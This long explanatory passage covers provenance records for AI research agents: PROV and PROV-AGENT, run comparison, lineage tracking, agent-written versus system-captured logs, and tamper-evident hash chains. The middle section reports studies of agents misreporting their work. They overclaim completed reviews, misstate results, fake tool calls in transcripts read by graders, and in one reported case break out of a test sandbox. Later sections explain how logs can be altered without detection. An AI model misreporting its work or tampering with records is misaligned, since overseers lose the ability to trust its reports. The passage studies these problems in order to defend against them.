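PROV defines a vocabulary for describing a history but doesn't specify how much of the history must be recorded. A `wasGeneratedBy` line needs only the entity and one further detail, which can be a time, so a valid record can say that a file appeared at 10:41 without naming the program that made it. Activities don't need start or end times, and PROV doesn't require a content hash, a seed or a package version.

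PROV also does not define the meaning of attributes that users add, such as `ex:seed`. Another laboratory might call the same thing `random_state`, or treat the seed as an entity that the run used. Both records would be correct PROV, but a query written for one would not find the seed in the other.

*Constraints of the PROV Data Model* (Cheney, Missier and colleagues, 2013) defines a valid PROV record as one that describes a consistent history. For example, no activity can use a file before the file exists, and nothing can be both an entity and an activity. The paper recommends, but doesn't require, that software check whether records are valid. The check can find careless mistakes, such as an average that uses a run's accuracy before the run has produced it. But if an agent invents a run and gives it plausible times, the record will pass.

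PROV has an optional feature, the bundle, for stating who wrote a record. A bundle is a named set of descriptions that is also an entity, so it can have its own author and creation time. A project could put the lines written by the research agent in one bundle and the lines captured by the harness in another, and attribute each bundle to its source.

### PROV-AGENT: adding prompts and model calls

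PROV has a type for software agents but none for a prompt or a model's answer. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds types for both. Earlier extensions covered scientific workflows (ProvONE) and the training of machine-learning models (PROV-ML), but not language-model agents that choose the next step of a workflow.

In PROV-AGENT, every model call is an activity. It uses a prompt and an entry with the model's name, provider and settings, and it generates a response, which the graph attributes to the agent. Each tool execution, such as running a function that submits a job, is also an activity. The PROV relation `wasInformedBy` connects two activities when one uses something the other produced, and here it links the tool execution to the model calls that led to it.

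Prompts and responses belong to the same general class as ordinary research data, so a single query can traverse both. Other entities record where a task ran, down to the GPU, and how heavily it used the hardware.

In the example, the backward query stopped at commit 7c1e9a4. With PROV-AGENT, it could continue from the commit to the execution of the agent's editing tool, then to the model call that requested the edit, and then to the prompt. If the prompt contained an error message from a crashed run, Maria would know that the message was part of the model's input when it requested the edit.

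Souza and colleagues collect this information with Flowcept, an open-source program that they extended for the purpose. It relies mainly on two additions to the agent's software. A decorator, which is a line placed above a Python function, makes Flowcept save the inputs and outputs each time the function runs. A wrapper around the connection to the language model saves each prompt and response, along with the model's name and settings, such as the temperature. Flowcept can also collect data from other sources, including MLflow. A central service combines everything in one database while the work is in progress.

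This works best when each tool does one well-defined thing, but a research agent often has a tool that can run any command. The decorator would save the command `python train.py` and the text it returned, but not the names of the files the program opened, so the `used` lines for the data would have to come from somewhere else. The first implementation saves only the agent's ID and name, although the model also allows for the versions of the agent's tools.

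Flowcept's *Data Schemas* documentation page describes how the database represents the graph. The database has records for workflows, tasks and stored objects, and each task has a `used` and a `generated` field. A shared agent ID links a tool execution to a model call. If an agent made 200 model calls, a query by that ID returns all 200. To find the one that led to run-042, the query also needs the times or the links between tasks, which Flowcept stores as well. In the paper, a model call informs a tool execution, but on the documentation page, a tool execution informs a model call. Both happen in practice, because the output of one command usually goes into the next prompt, but anyone writing a query needs to know which direction the database records.

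### What the PROV-AGENT test showed

Souza and colleagues tried PROV-AGENT on a workflow modelled on metal 3D printing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The printer builds a part layer by layer, and sensors collect data on each layer. A physics simulation on a supercomputer predicts the effect of several settings for the next layer, and another program scores the predictions. An agent asks GPT-4o, a language model hosted in the cloud, which settings to use. Each decision is an input to the next, so a mistake on layer 2 could affect every layer above it.

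The paper gives five example queries. One traces a decision back to the first sensor data, another retrieves the options and scores for layer 2 together with the model's answer, and a third finds the prompt behind a surprising decision. The fourth follows a decision forward to the last layer, and the fifth goes in both directions to find where an error started and what it affected.

Souza and colleagues call this a preliminary evaluation. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development, so the test workflow only mimicked the real one. The queries show that the graph can connect a sensor reading, a prompt and a decision made at different sites. The test did not measure how many events Flowcept missed, how much it slowed the workflow, or how often its plain-English chat interface gave the right answer.

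The queries also start from a decision that someone already finds suspicious, so the graph helps explain such decisions but not find them. Its explanations are limited too, because the reasons a model gives in its response may have had little to do with its choice.

### Finding the step where two executions diverge

A different sort of question comes up when someone repeats an experiment and gets another result. Missier, Woodman and colleagues (2014), in *Provenance and data differencing for workflow reproducibility analysis*, developed an algorithm called PDIFF that compares the graphs of two executions. They describe an execution as

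tr = exec(W, d, ED, wfms)

Here W is the workflow, the chain of processing steps, and d is the input data. ED is the set of external dependencies, such as outside services and databases, and wfms is the software that runs the workflow. The result, tr, is the trace, a graph of `used` and `wasGeneratedBy` links. Two executions can give different outputs because W, d, ED, or wfms changed or because a step involves chance.

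PDIFF starts at the outputs and moves up both graphs at the same time:

1. It compares the two outputs. If they differ, it notes the pair and moves to the steps that produced them.
2. If both steps ran the same program in the same version, it compares their inputs one by one and continues upwards from there.
3. If only the version differs, it notes that and continues.
4. If the programs differ, it notes that and searches both graphs for the nearest earlier step that they have in common. It records the parts that it skipped and resumes from the common step.

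In one worked example, a workflow has three inputs, two of which change between executions. The first step produces the same intermediate result from the old and new versions of one input, so the change to that input can't explain the different output. PDIFF reports a single path from the output back to the other changed input.

The same method could help the reader who repeated the 84.2% experiment and got 82.9%. Suppose she recorded her rerun in the same way as the original:

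| Compared item | Original | Rerun | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table cell | 84.2% | 82.9% | No |
| Accuracy, seed 11 | 83.7% | 82.3% | No |
| Accuracy, seed 12 | 84.1% | 82.8% | No |
| Accuracy, seed 13 | 84.8% | 83.6% | No |
| Training code | 7c1e9a4 | 7c1e9a4 | Yes |
| Package list | 61 packages | Same 61 packages | Yes |
| Data file | b81f… | 2d6a… | No |

The search ends at the data file, so she can set the libraries aside and compare the two copies. This doesn't prove that the data caused the gap. To check, she could rerun the experiment with the b81f file and see whether the accuracy returns to about 84.2%. Without the package list in the graph, she could not have ruled out the libraries.

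An exact comparison is often too strict for machine learning. PDIFF compares intermediate results by their hashes, so it would flag the weights of two neural networks as different even if the only cause was rounding on the GPU. For final outputs, Missier and colleagues choose the comparison by data type. For text files, they measure the share of unchanged lines. For predictive models, they use analysis of covariance to test whether both models' predictions relate to the observed values in the same way. A similar tolerance would suit accuracy scores, because a gap of 0.2 points needs no explanation if two runs with the same seed normally differ by that much.

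The comparison takes little compute. If the two graphs are identical and have 1,000 nodes each, PDIFF needs about 1,000 steps. In the worst case, when the programs differ at the last step and the graphs share only the first, it needs roughly a million simple comparisons (1,000 × 1,000).

PDIFF depends on the two graphs being similar, and Missier and colleagues give no formal guarantee that it finds every structural difference. It handles only executions that finish, and in 2014 it was a prototype not yet tested with users. These limits matter more for agents than for ordinary workflows, because two executions of one training program have nearly the same graph, while two sessions of the same research agent may try different ideas in a different order. When very different workflows produce the same kind of output, PDIFF reports only that it found no common step.

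### Which experiment did this one come from?

Experiments also build on each other. An agent may copy an earlier program, change one part and call the result a new candidate. Git stores this link automatically because each commit records its parent. But it can't link candidates that nobody committed, such as the failed ones in Safdar and Saadeldin's project.

Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026), in *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages*, describe Praxist, a system that keeps parent links for failed experiments as well as successful ones. In each round, or generation, several agents work in parallel, each starting from a plan that names the mechanism to test, the earlier line of work it extends, and the evidence that would support or weaken the idea. Each agent then builds an artifact, the set of files needed to rerun the attempt, and an external program scores it.

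Praxist turns each score into one or more findings, which can be positive, negative, diagnostic, uncertain or procedural. It links findings with relations such as "derived from", "supports" and "challenges". A failure stays in the graph as a warning to later agents. In PROV, the basic parent link would be a line such as `wasDerivedFrom(ex:candidate-12, ex:candidate-7)`. Praxist uses its own format, spread over several files, so someone tracing a result has to follow shared identifiers from one file to the next. A package format such as RO-Crate could bundle these files with the artifacts.

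Parent links are especially useful when an early experiment turns out to be flawed. Suppose candidate 7 accidentally trained on the test reviews, and candidate 12 started from its saved weights. Candidate 12's code could look clean, but its score would still be too high. A forward query from candidate 7 would find candidate 12.

When Li and colleagues tested Praxist on MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, they excluded every attempt from a lineage they considered contaminated, rather than giving it less weight. They rejected 90,423 attempts over the whole campaign. For nine of the 75 tasks, they excluded the entire lineage behind the best attempt so far and used a clean submission instead, which lowered the medal on four.

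Praxist still won 60 medals, compared with 55 for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. But the two systems used different language models, each ran the benchmark only once, and Praxist's developers ran the test and chose the exclusions, so the comparison can't show how much the lineage contributed to the score.

Excluding all descendants of a flawed parent is cautious because it also removes candidates that copied only the parent's harmless parts. The rule works only if the parent links are complete, and an agent could take an idea from another agent's work without recording it. Praxist reduces this risk by letting parallel agents exchange information only through published findings.

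## Should the agent write the record, or the system around it?

Either the agent or the system around it can record a link in these graphs, such as the fact that run-042 used the reviews file. The agent can type the link into a log, or write `train.py` so that the program reports the file to an experiment tracker. Such a record is self-declared, because the agent is describing its own work. In system-level capture, the harness or operating system detects that the program opened the file and records the link without the agent's help.

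A record written by the agent can be wrong because the agent was careless or misreported its work. Software that monitors the agent from outside doesn't depend on the agent's honesty, but it misses whatever happens beyond what it monitors, and it can't provide the reasons for an experiment.

### Notebooks, tracker calls and results files

A simple example of a self-declared record comes from autoresearch, a repository that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in 2026. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) describes how an agent there works unattended overnight, repeatedly changing a training program, running it for a fixed time, evaluating the result, keeping or discarding the change and recording the outcome. The training program computes the score, but the agent enters it in the results table and labels the attempt, so the table is still the agent's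 own account of the measurements.

The research loop in *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) makes an agent's own account easier to check. In every iteration, the agent records the analysis script, the training script, the list of input features and a file of metrics in a single commit. The branch is append-only, so the log also includes attempts that the agent discarded and attempts that crashed. The agent still classifies each attempt itself, but a reader who distrusts the classification can check out the commit, rerun the script and compare the output byte for byte.

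Safdar and Saadeldin relied on a fixed template instead. For every idea, the agent had to write down its motivation, the related literature, the exact change, the parameter and compute budget, and the result. It had to read the log at the start of each session and add to it before submitting each experiment. Writing the motivation before the job starts keeps the agent from adjusting it to the result. But the rule works only if the agent follows it or the software that submits jobs refuses to start one without an entry.

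Only a record written by the agent can include the agent's reasons for what it did. For example, the log for run-042 might include the sentence "learning rate lowered because the loss jumped around at 0.001". File tracing could not produce that sentence, and without it a reader would see only that the rate changed.

People find such records tedious to keep. In *K-Dense BYOK*, which describes an open-source research assistant, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) note that electronic lab notebooks have been slow to catch on in academic laboratories, partly because they add work. An agent removes this obstacle, since its developers can require it to write the entry before taking the next step.

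Even a diligent agent can get an entry wrong. If `train.py` sends the learning rate to the tracker before it applies the override from the launch command, the tracker will show 0.001 for all three runs behind the 84.2% result, although they trained with 0.0003. The error is unintentional, and the record looks like any other automatic log.

### How often agents misreport their own work

A self-declared record is only as reliable as the agent's account of what it did. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its actions to graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. It then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure.

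The problem persisted more than a year later. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on twelve models to review folders of files, such as a collection of mathematical proofs or the code of a payments service, and to explain what they had covered. The researchers then used the agents' tool calls to work out which files had reached the model. Their standard was lenient, since a file counted if the model had received even one line that appeared in no other file. Every folder fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

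| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent read something from every file | 366 |
| It skipped files and admitted this | 152 |
| It skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 |
| It skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 |

The agents skipped at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs, and 80.4% of those 774 runs ended in a misleading report. The share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. It was 93.6% across the three GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released after its work on o3.

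Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. A research agent that reports "I checked the training logs of all 150 runs for errors" makes the same type of claim, and it is just as hard for a reader to judge.

These rates apply to long, tedious reviews, not to all agent work. Smyth and colleagues used only five scenarios and made them demanding, because simpler folders didn't reliably produce the behaviour. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether each report disclosed the gap. But model developers have found the problem too. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic reports measurements of false claims of completion in the system cards (the safety documents that accompany its models) for the Claude 5 family, and acknowledges in the card for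 Opus 5 that the model may pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours OpenAI found in coding work.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents and compared each with its session log. In 162 reports (37.24%), at least one claim contradicted the log or went beyond what it could support.

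To find out what kinds of errors agents make, they also classified 339 claims from cases in which a user challenged the agent and the agent conceded. The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two groups.

| Type of error | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported that a plugin "should start normally" after testing it only against a stand-in for the real service, and the plugin still hung |
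| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 open tasks when the folder contained 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for silent playback, although its tests hadn't isolated that component |
| Evidence from the wrong place | 8.3% | The agent reported that a new version was running well, but the health check belonged to an older commit |

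Users can only challenge errors they notice, so the shares may differ among all false claims. In many of these cases the agent had made real edits and the tests had passed. For a research record, that is harder to deal with than pure invention. If an agent tests one version of `train.py`, edits it again and reports the old score for the new version, it leaves behind a genuine log of a real 84.1% score.

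*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, describes similar cases. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two tasks had scored zero in every round of tuning, although its own records included scores of 36 and 22 for one of them.

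There is less evidence from scientific work. Brueckner and colleagues cite their own earlier benchmark, in which nine models worked on requests from real scientists. AI judges found overclaiming, the most common failure, in 31.4% of assessments. Brueckner and colleagues work for K-Dense, which gives the research assistant away but sells a hosted research platform, so the company has a financial interest in the problem being large.

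Agents do not always misreport their work, however. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested fourteen combinations of model and software on small code repositories that each offered a shortcut. In 12 runs each, most never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, and two of the commercial products did so twice. Agents seem to misreport less on short tasks with a clear end than on long ones, though the two studies differ in too many other ways to prove it.

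None of these figures shows that an agent intended to mislead anyone, but intent makes little difference for record-keeping. If between a few and a few dozen of every hundred reports contain a false claim, and the false ones read just like the true ones, a reader needs a second source.

### Recording from the operating system

Software that records what other programs do is older than research agents. A program has to open files through the operating system, using requests known as system calls. Software that observes these requests can list every file the program accessed without any cooperation from the program's author.

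Four tools show how differently this can work:

- noWorkflow records Python scripts from inside Python. It saves the functions the script calls, with their arguments and return values, as well as the files it opens and the modules it loads.
- ReproZip follows the system calls of any program on Linux. It then packs the program, its data and the libraries it used into one bundle that can run on another machine.
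- PASS, a research system from Harvard, built the recording into the operating system and its file storage, so that every file carried its own history.
- CamFlow, a later system, also records inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and can export its graph in a format based on PROV.

For run-042, a recorder of system calls might produce something like this (an invented and heavily shortened example):

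```
10:22:00  process 5120 starts  python train.py --config reviews.yaml --lr 0.0003 --seed 12
10:22:01  process 5120 reads   /opt/venv/lib/python3.12/site-packages/torch/__init__.py
          ... 2,300 more library files ...
10:22:09  process 5120 reads   reviews.yaml
10:22:09  process 5120 reads   reviews.csv
10:40:58  process 5120 writes  predictions.csv
10:40:58  process 5120 writes  train.log
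```

This record is much harder to get wrong than a notebook. It lists library files that the agent would never have thought to include, and it would also list any file of answers that `train.py` read. But more than 99% of the lines concern libraries, and the two that matter most to a reader, `reviews.csv` and `predictions.csv`, look the same as the rest. The trace doesn't show that rows 9,001 to 10,000 are the test data or that 84.1% is the accuracy. It includes the learning rate and seed only because the agent happened to put them in the command.

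The number of links grows even faster for long-running programs. Suppose the harness is a single process that reads 400 files over a day and then writes 50. The operating system can't determine which of the 400 influenced which of the 50, so a recorder designed not to miss any dependency links each output to every earlier input. This gives 20,000 links, most of them meaningless. Researchers call this dependency explosion. A forward query from one faulty file would then return all 50 outputs, so the graph wouldn't help Maria.

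An operating-system recorder is also poorly placed to record the agent. When the harness sends a prompt to a hosted model, the recorder can log the encrypted connection to the provider, but the text of the prompt is available one level up, in the harness. An agent can't easily avoid a recorder at the lowest level, but that recorder captures little about what the activity means. A recorder higher up can capture tool names, prompts and answers, but it depends on more software behaving as intended. For instance, noWorkflow gets function names by working inside Python, so it can't follow a program written in another language.

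### K-Dense BYOK: a log the agent has no tool to write to

K-Dense BYOK ("bring your own keys") is a research assistant that scientists run on their own computers with a language model of their choice. The version that Brueckner and colleagues describe, released in September 2026, keeps two records. The agent, Kady, writes a notebook of hypotheses, methods, observations and decisions. The application that runs Kady writes a provenance log from the same stream of events that drives its user interface. Kady has no tool for writing to the log because, the developers argue, a record that the model could write would not be evidence about the model.

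Each tool call adds one line to the log. The line contains the tool, its inputs, the time, the run it belonged to, the model, and the files the step read and wrote, each with its SHA-256 hash. When the user opens a file, the application shows the file's current hash, the step that produced it, the inputs of that step, and every notebook entry that cites the file.

The difficult part is deciding which step touched which file. If the agent uses a tool for reading or editing, the tool names its file and the matter is settled. But agents produce most of their results by running a command such as `python train.py`, and the application can't see inside the command. It therefore compares the working folder before and after. The recorder then puts one of three labels on every link between a step and a file. Applied to run-042 and the steps around it, the labels would look like this:

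| Step | What happened | Label of the link |
|---|---|---|
| 211 | The agent changed `train.py` with its editing tool | Observed: the tool named the file |
| 212 | The agent launched run-042, and `predictions.csv` appeared in the folder | Observed: no neighbouring step could have caused the change |
| 213 and 214 | Two short commands finished before the first comparison of the folder, and `summary.csv` was new | Inferred: either command could have written it |
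| 215 | The agent stated that its table depended on `notes.txt` | Declared: only the model's word supports it |

The recorder never upgrades a declared link. A reader can therefore run a lineage query over the observed links alone, then add the inferred ones and see how much the answer changes. Ordinary PROV has no built-in way to distinguish these types of links.

The hashes also help catch outdated references. If the agent writes in its notebook that "Figure 2 shows a clear gain", then fixes a bug and regenerates the figure, the sentence refers to a figure that no longer exists. The application compares hashes to label every file as current, stale or unverified, and it flags any citation older than the latest version of the file. To correct the notebook, the agent adds a new entry that replaces the old one. The old entry stays visible but struck through, so a reader can see that a conclusion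 changed.

Brueckner and colleagues list the gaps in their system, some of which are large for machine-learning research. The log doesn't record random seeds or the versions of Python and its libraries, so it can prove which `train.py` the agent had on disk but lacks information needed to run it again. It also omits the application's version and any steps that run on rented cloud machines, where an agent on an ordinary laptop would have to train any sizeable neural network. The application keeps a separate record of these cloud jobs to recover them after an interruption.

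Comparing the folders can find files that changed, but reading a file doesn't change its contents. So the comparison alone can't show that `train.py` read `reviews.csv`, the link that Maria's forward query depends on. Running the command under a tool such as ReproZip would show it.

The recorder also has size limits. It doesn't hash files above 512 MB, and the full weights of a 14-billion-parameter model, like the largest in the personas project, take up about 28 GB in a common format. It stores at most 200 file links and 4 KB of tool inputs per step, so if an agent types a long program directly into a command instead of saving it as a file, the log keeps only a shortened preview. Unlike many other tools, the recorder marks every step where one of these limits applied, so a reader can tell whether a link is missing because of a limit or because the recorder found nothing.

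When Kady hands work to a helper agent, the application reconstructs the files from the helper's session afterwards. It does this only one level down, so if the helper passes work to another helper, the log does not include the second helper's session.

The weakest point is the operating-system account, because the agent runs commands with the same permissions as the researcher. The developers warn that nothing stops it from reading the researcher's saved passwords. The log is a plain-text file in the project folder, and although Kady has no dedicated tool for writing to it, an ordinary shell command could presumably edit it. Hash chains can make such a change detectable, but only a separate account or machine would prevent it.

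In 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working in isolation on a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Smyth and colleagues cite the investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It found that agents expecting a grader to read their transcripts had tried out ways of tampering with them, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. A trajectory counts as system-level capture only if the agent cannot insert text that looks like the harness's own entries.

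There is no independent evidence yet of how well the K-Dense log works. Brueckner and colleagues compared the assistant with two commercial platforms, but graded the files it delivered, not the log. Nobody has published how many file links the recorder gets right, misses or labels as inferred. A test using scripts with known inputs and outputs could measure this fairly easily.

### Registering a run before it starts

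Both approaches so far describe work while it happens or afterward. A launcher instead requires the description before it starts the run.

Poolside, which makes the Laguna models, calls its version "experiments as code". According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, the configuration that researchers register for each job goes to Dagster, a program that manages chains of computing tasks and tracks everything the job depends on. Poolside's AI agents use the same entry point. Poolside can use the resulting dependency graph to trace a token of training data back through filtering and duplicate removal to its source document, and to trace any saved model or test score back to the training run that produced it.

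To train the review classifier, the agent might ask the launcher to start `train.py` with seed 12 and a learning rate of 0.0003. The launcher checks for uncommitted changes, hashes `reviews.csv`, and assigns the name run-042. It saves all of this with the complete configuration and the container image before it requests a GPU.

The agent still chooses every setting but no longer decides which ones are recorded, and the learning rate mistake described above can't occur if the program receives its settings from the launcher. The launcher also creates the record before anyone knows the result, so run-042 will have an entry even if it crashes after two minutes or scores a disappointing 71%. Those are the runs an agent is most likely to leave out of a log it writes itself. The entries are also easy to interpret, since the launcher stores "learning rate: 0.0003" instead of a list of a few thousand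 opened files.

A registration describes what the agent requested, which can differ from what happened. `train.py` could ignore the learning rate it received or read a data file that the registration doesn't list. If the agent wrote `train.py`, the program could also print "accuracy: 0.841" without testing anything, and the launcher would attach the invented figure to an accurate registration. To prevent this, a separate program that the agent can't edit should calculate the score from the saved predictions. Praxist's external scoring program does a similar job.

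The agent also has to use the launcher. An agent with a command line on a machine that has its own GPU can type `python train.py`, and the run won't be registered. A company like Poolside, whose jobs run on a shared cluster, can prevent this by making the launcher the only way to get a GPU. Poolside's report doesn't state whether anything can bypass the system, and it gives no measurements of how complete the history is. A university group whose agent works on a single rented machine would have to build the restriction itself, for example by running the agent in one container and the experiments in another.

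Shared clusters already offer a modest form of registration. In Safdar and Saadeldin's project, every experiment went through the cluster's job scheduler, which runs only the jobs submitted to it. One idea can take several jobs, but someone could check whether each job has an entry in the agent's research log.

### Comparing the two records

It makes sense to keep both the agent's notebook, which contains the reasons, and the system's log, which contains the events. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026), an agent worked on theorems about a component of language models. It kept a list of the approaches it had tried and their status, while the platform recorded its prompts, messages and tool calls. Together, the two records made it possible to reconstruct why the agent had completed some approaches and abandoned others, but this took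 a lot of reading. Some of the progress the agent reported also did not hold up when checked.

Keeping both records also makes it possible to check one against the other. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares an agent's plan, its final report and the log of the tool calls it executed. It first translates all three into the same six types of action, since a sentence in a report is hard to compare directly with a line in a log.

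In the example project, a comparison between Kady-style records might look like this:

| Agent's notebook | System's log | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| "Removed duplicate reviews before run-042" | The hash of `reviews.csv` was b81f… before and after | The file never changed, so the claim is false or concerns another file |
| "Read the training logs of all three runs" | Only the log of run-041 reached the model | The claim has no support for two of the runs |
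| "Took the learning rate from run-035" | Run-035 finished first and wrote 0.0003 to `best_lr.json` | The events fit the claim but don't prove that this was the reason |
| No entry | A further run started at 11:48 and stopped after two minutes | Someone should find out what it was |

As the third row shows, a log can refute a stated reason if the events happened in the wrong order, but it can't confirm one.

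The fixed part of record-keeping is easy to automate. In *FARS*, the system that wrote 166 papers, the agent assesses its own experiments and the harness checks that the expected outputs are complete. Its developers note that an agent might add unrequested experiments, change the success criteria or declare success on partial results, and that this is hard to detect later if the same agent both does the work and reports on it. A completeness check would show that the results of run-043 are missing, but not that a figure in the file is wrong.

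Comparing free text with a log takes more judgement. FaithDetector, a tool built by Yang and colleagues, uses GPT-6 Astra to check each claim in a report for evidence in the session log. With only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims, the same model caught 59.71% of them. With instructions based on the error types in the table above, it caught 86.98% in the same reports and logs, and about nine in ten of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. That is accurate enough to point a human reader to doubtful sentences, but it would still miss roughly one unfaithful claim in eight. The test covered coding reports, and the team that built the tool also produced the reference answers.

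Some of the false alarms depend on how a missing record is treated. In one report, an agent wrote that an installation command had created a file. The log showed that the file hadn't existed before and that the command had succeeded, but it contained no later check for the file. FaithDetector flagged the claim, while the human annotators accepted it because the command normally creates the file.

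In other cases the log can't settle the question. Yang and colleagues had to leave 56 of 395 claims that users had challenged and agents had conceded unclassified, because the records didn't establish the state of the work at the time. Gaps in a system-level log create more such cases. If Kady's notebook describes a training job on a rented GPU and the provenance log has no trace of it, the job may never have run, or the log may not cover remote work. A missing entry is evidence against the agent only if the system would have recorded the event.

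## How can a reader tell that the record was not altered later?

Suppose run-042 finished on 14 September with 841 correct answers and left an accurate log. A week later, someone changes 841 to 851 in the log and adjusts ten lines of the predictions file to match. The average in the paper rises from 84.2% to 84.5%, and both files look as genuine as before.

Readers often miss a later alteration, even when they read the record closely. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) copied 115 records of coding agents' work and carefully removed, rewrote or added one passage in each copy. Language models and people then judged the records one at a time. One model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

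With cryptographic methods, a reader compares codes instead of making this judgement. The methods differ in how much someone must control to alter the record without being detected.

### Listing the hash of every file

The simplest protection is a list of files with their content hashes. SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same result. For run-042, the list might include these lines:

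```
b81f…  reviews.csv
90ae…  run-042/train.log
3f72…  run-042/predictions.csv
```

If the log now hashes to 6ad0… instead of 90ae…, a reader knows that the log has changed, but not whether the change was a stray space or a different accuracy value.

A hash can reveal only changes made after it was computed. K-Dense BYOK, for example, hashes a helper agent's files only when it collects them, which may be some time after the helper wrote them. Software also has to detect when a file needs hashing again. According to Brueckner and colleagues, their recorder looks for changes in a file's size or modification time, so it misses a rewrite that preserves both, such as one that changes 841 to 851 and keeps the same modification time.

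Few agents provide a list of files with hashes. Brueckner and colleagues inspected what three AI research assistants, including their own, delivered for twenty prompts, and found that all three rarely included one.

The main weakness is that anyone who can edit the log can usually edit the list too. They can replace 90ae… with 6ad0… in the list, and the list will match the log again.

### Chaining the entries

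In a hash chain, each new entry in a log includes the hash of the entry before it. The hash of an entry therefore depends on everything that came earlier. A chain for the three runs could look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | run-041: 837 correct | 0000… | a3c1… |
| 2 | run-042: 841 correct | a3c1… | 5e07… |
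| 3 | run-043: 848 correct | 5e07… | d94b… |

The last column is the hash of everything else in the row. Entry 1 has no predecessor, so it starts from a row of zeros. Now someone changes 841 to 851 in entry 2:

1. A reader who recomputes the hash of entry 2 gets 1f6a…, but the table has 5e07…, so the edit is visible.
2. The editor replaces 5e07… with 1f6a… in entry 2. Entry 3 still gives 5e07… as the hash of its predecessor.
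3. The editor corrects that as well. The content of entry 3 has now changed, so its hash becomes 77c2… instead of d94b….
4. The editor replaces d94b… too. There is no entry 4, so every row is consistent again.

A chain forces anyone who edits an old entry to rewrite every later one. This exposes careless edits and edits by someone who can reach only part of the log. It does not stop someone who can edit the whole file, because the rewriting takes almost no time. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) measured a median of about 48 microseconds to record an event in a chained log. At that speed, a computer could rebuild a chain of 10,000 entries in about half a second.

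Cutting off the end of the log is even easier. If the editor deletes entry 3, the last one, because run-043 went badly, entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain exposed edits and deletions at nine of them, but not at the final event, because no event came after it.

Checking a chain is easy to automate. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling which tools an agent may use, gives each row a number and a hash, and its checking program reports whether the first break is a missing number, a wrong link or a changed row. It writes each row's fields in a fixed format before hashing, because reordering the fields would change the hash.

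Researchers who use Git already have a hash chain. Git computes each commit's identifier from its files, message, dates and parent commit's identifier, so if the agent changes an old commit, all later identifiers change. But Git has commands for rewriting a project's history, and the author's computer supplies the dates. A history with plausible dates therefore doesn't prove that the commits are old.

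### Leaving the latest hash with an outsider

After the editor rebuilds the chain, the one remaining difference is the last hash, which is now 77c2… instead of d94b…. If Maria had sent d94b… to someone outside the project on the evening of 14 September, anyone could compare the two hashes and see that the log is not the one that existed that day. Anyone could also detect a shortened log, because none of its entries would have the hash d94b…. The outsider doesn't need the log and can't read any results from the hash.

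*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) addressed this problem for digital documents by proposing procedures that make it infeasible to give a document a false date, even if the timestamping service helps. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) stated the principle behind such procedures. To show that a document existed before some moment, its author has to cause an event that depends on the document and that other people can observe. To show that it was created after some moment, the author has to include something nobody could have predicted earlier, such as that day's closing share prices.

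The outsider has to be a genuine outsider. As *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, a log that the same organisation runs can make tampering evident, but readers still have to trust that organisation. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare several options:

| What the project does with its latest hash | Whom or what a reader has to trust |
|---|---|
| Signs it with its own key | Whoever holds the key |
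| Sends it to a timestamping authority, which adds the time and signs both | The authority |
| Enters it in a public transparency log | The operator of the log |
| Writes it to a public blockchain | That the blockchain remains available and nobody can rewrite it |

They favour the blockchain for disputes between organisations that never agreed on a neutral party, but accept that a timestamping authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed on one. Research papers seldom involve such disputes, and a journal or conference could name a timestamping service that it accepts.

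The outside copy protects only entries made before the project sent it. If Maria sends a hash every evening, someone could still alter that day's runs in the afternoon. If she sends one only when the paper is finished, it can't show whether entries were changed in the weeks before. Sending hashes more often costs more, but not much on a low-cost network. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing one hash for every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on such a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Both figures rest on assumed prices. At the lower rate, a project with 150 runs could publish a hash after every run for about 35 cents.

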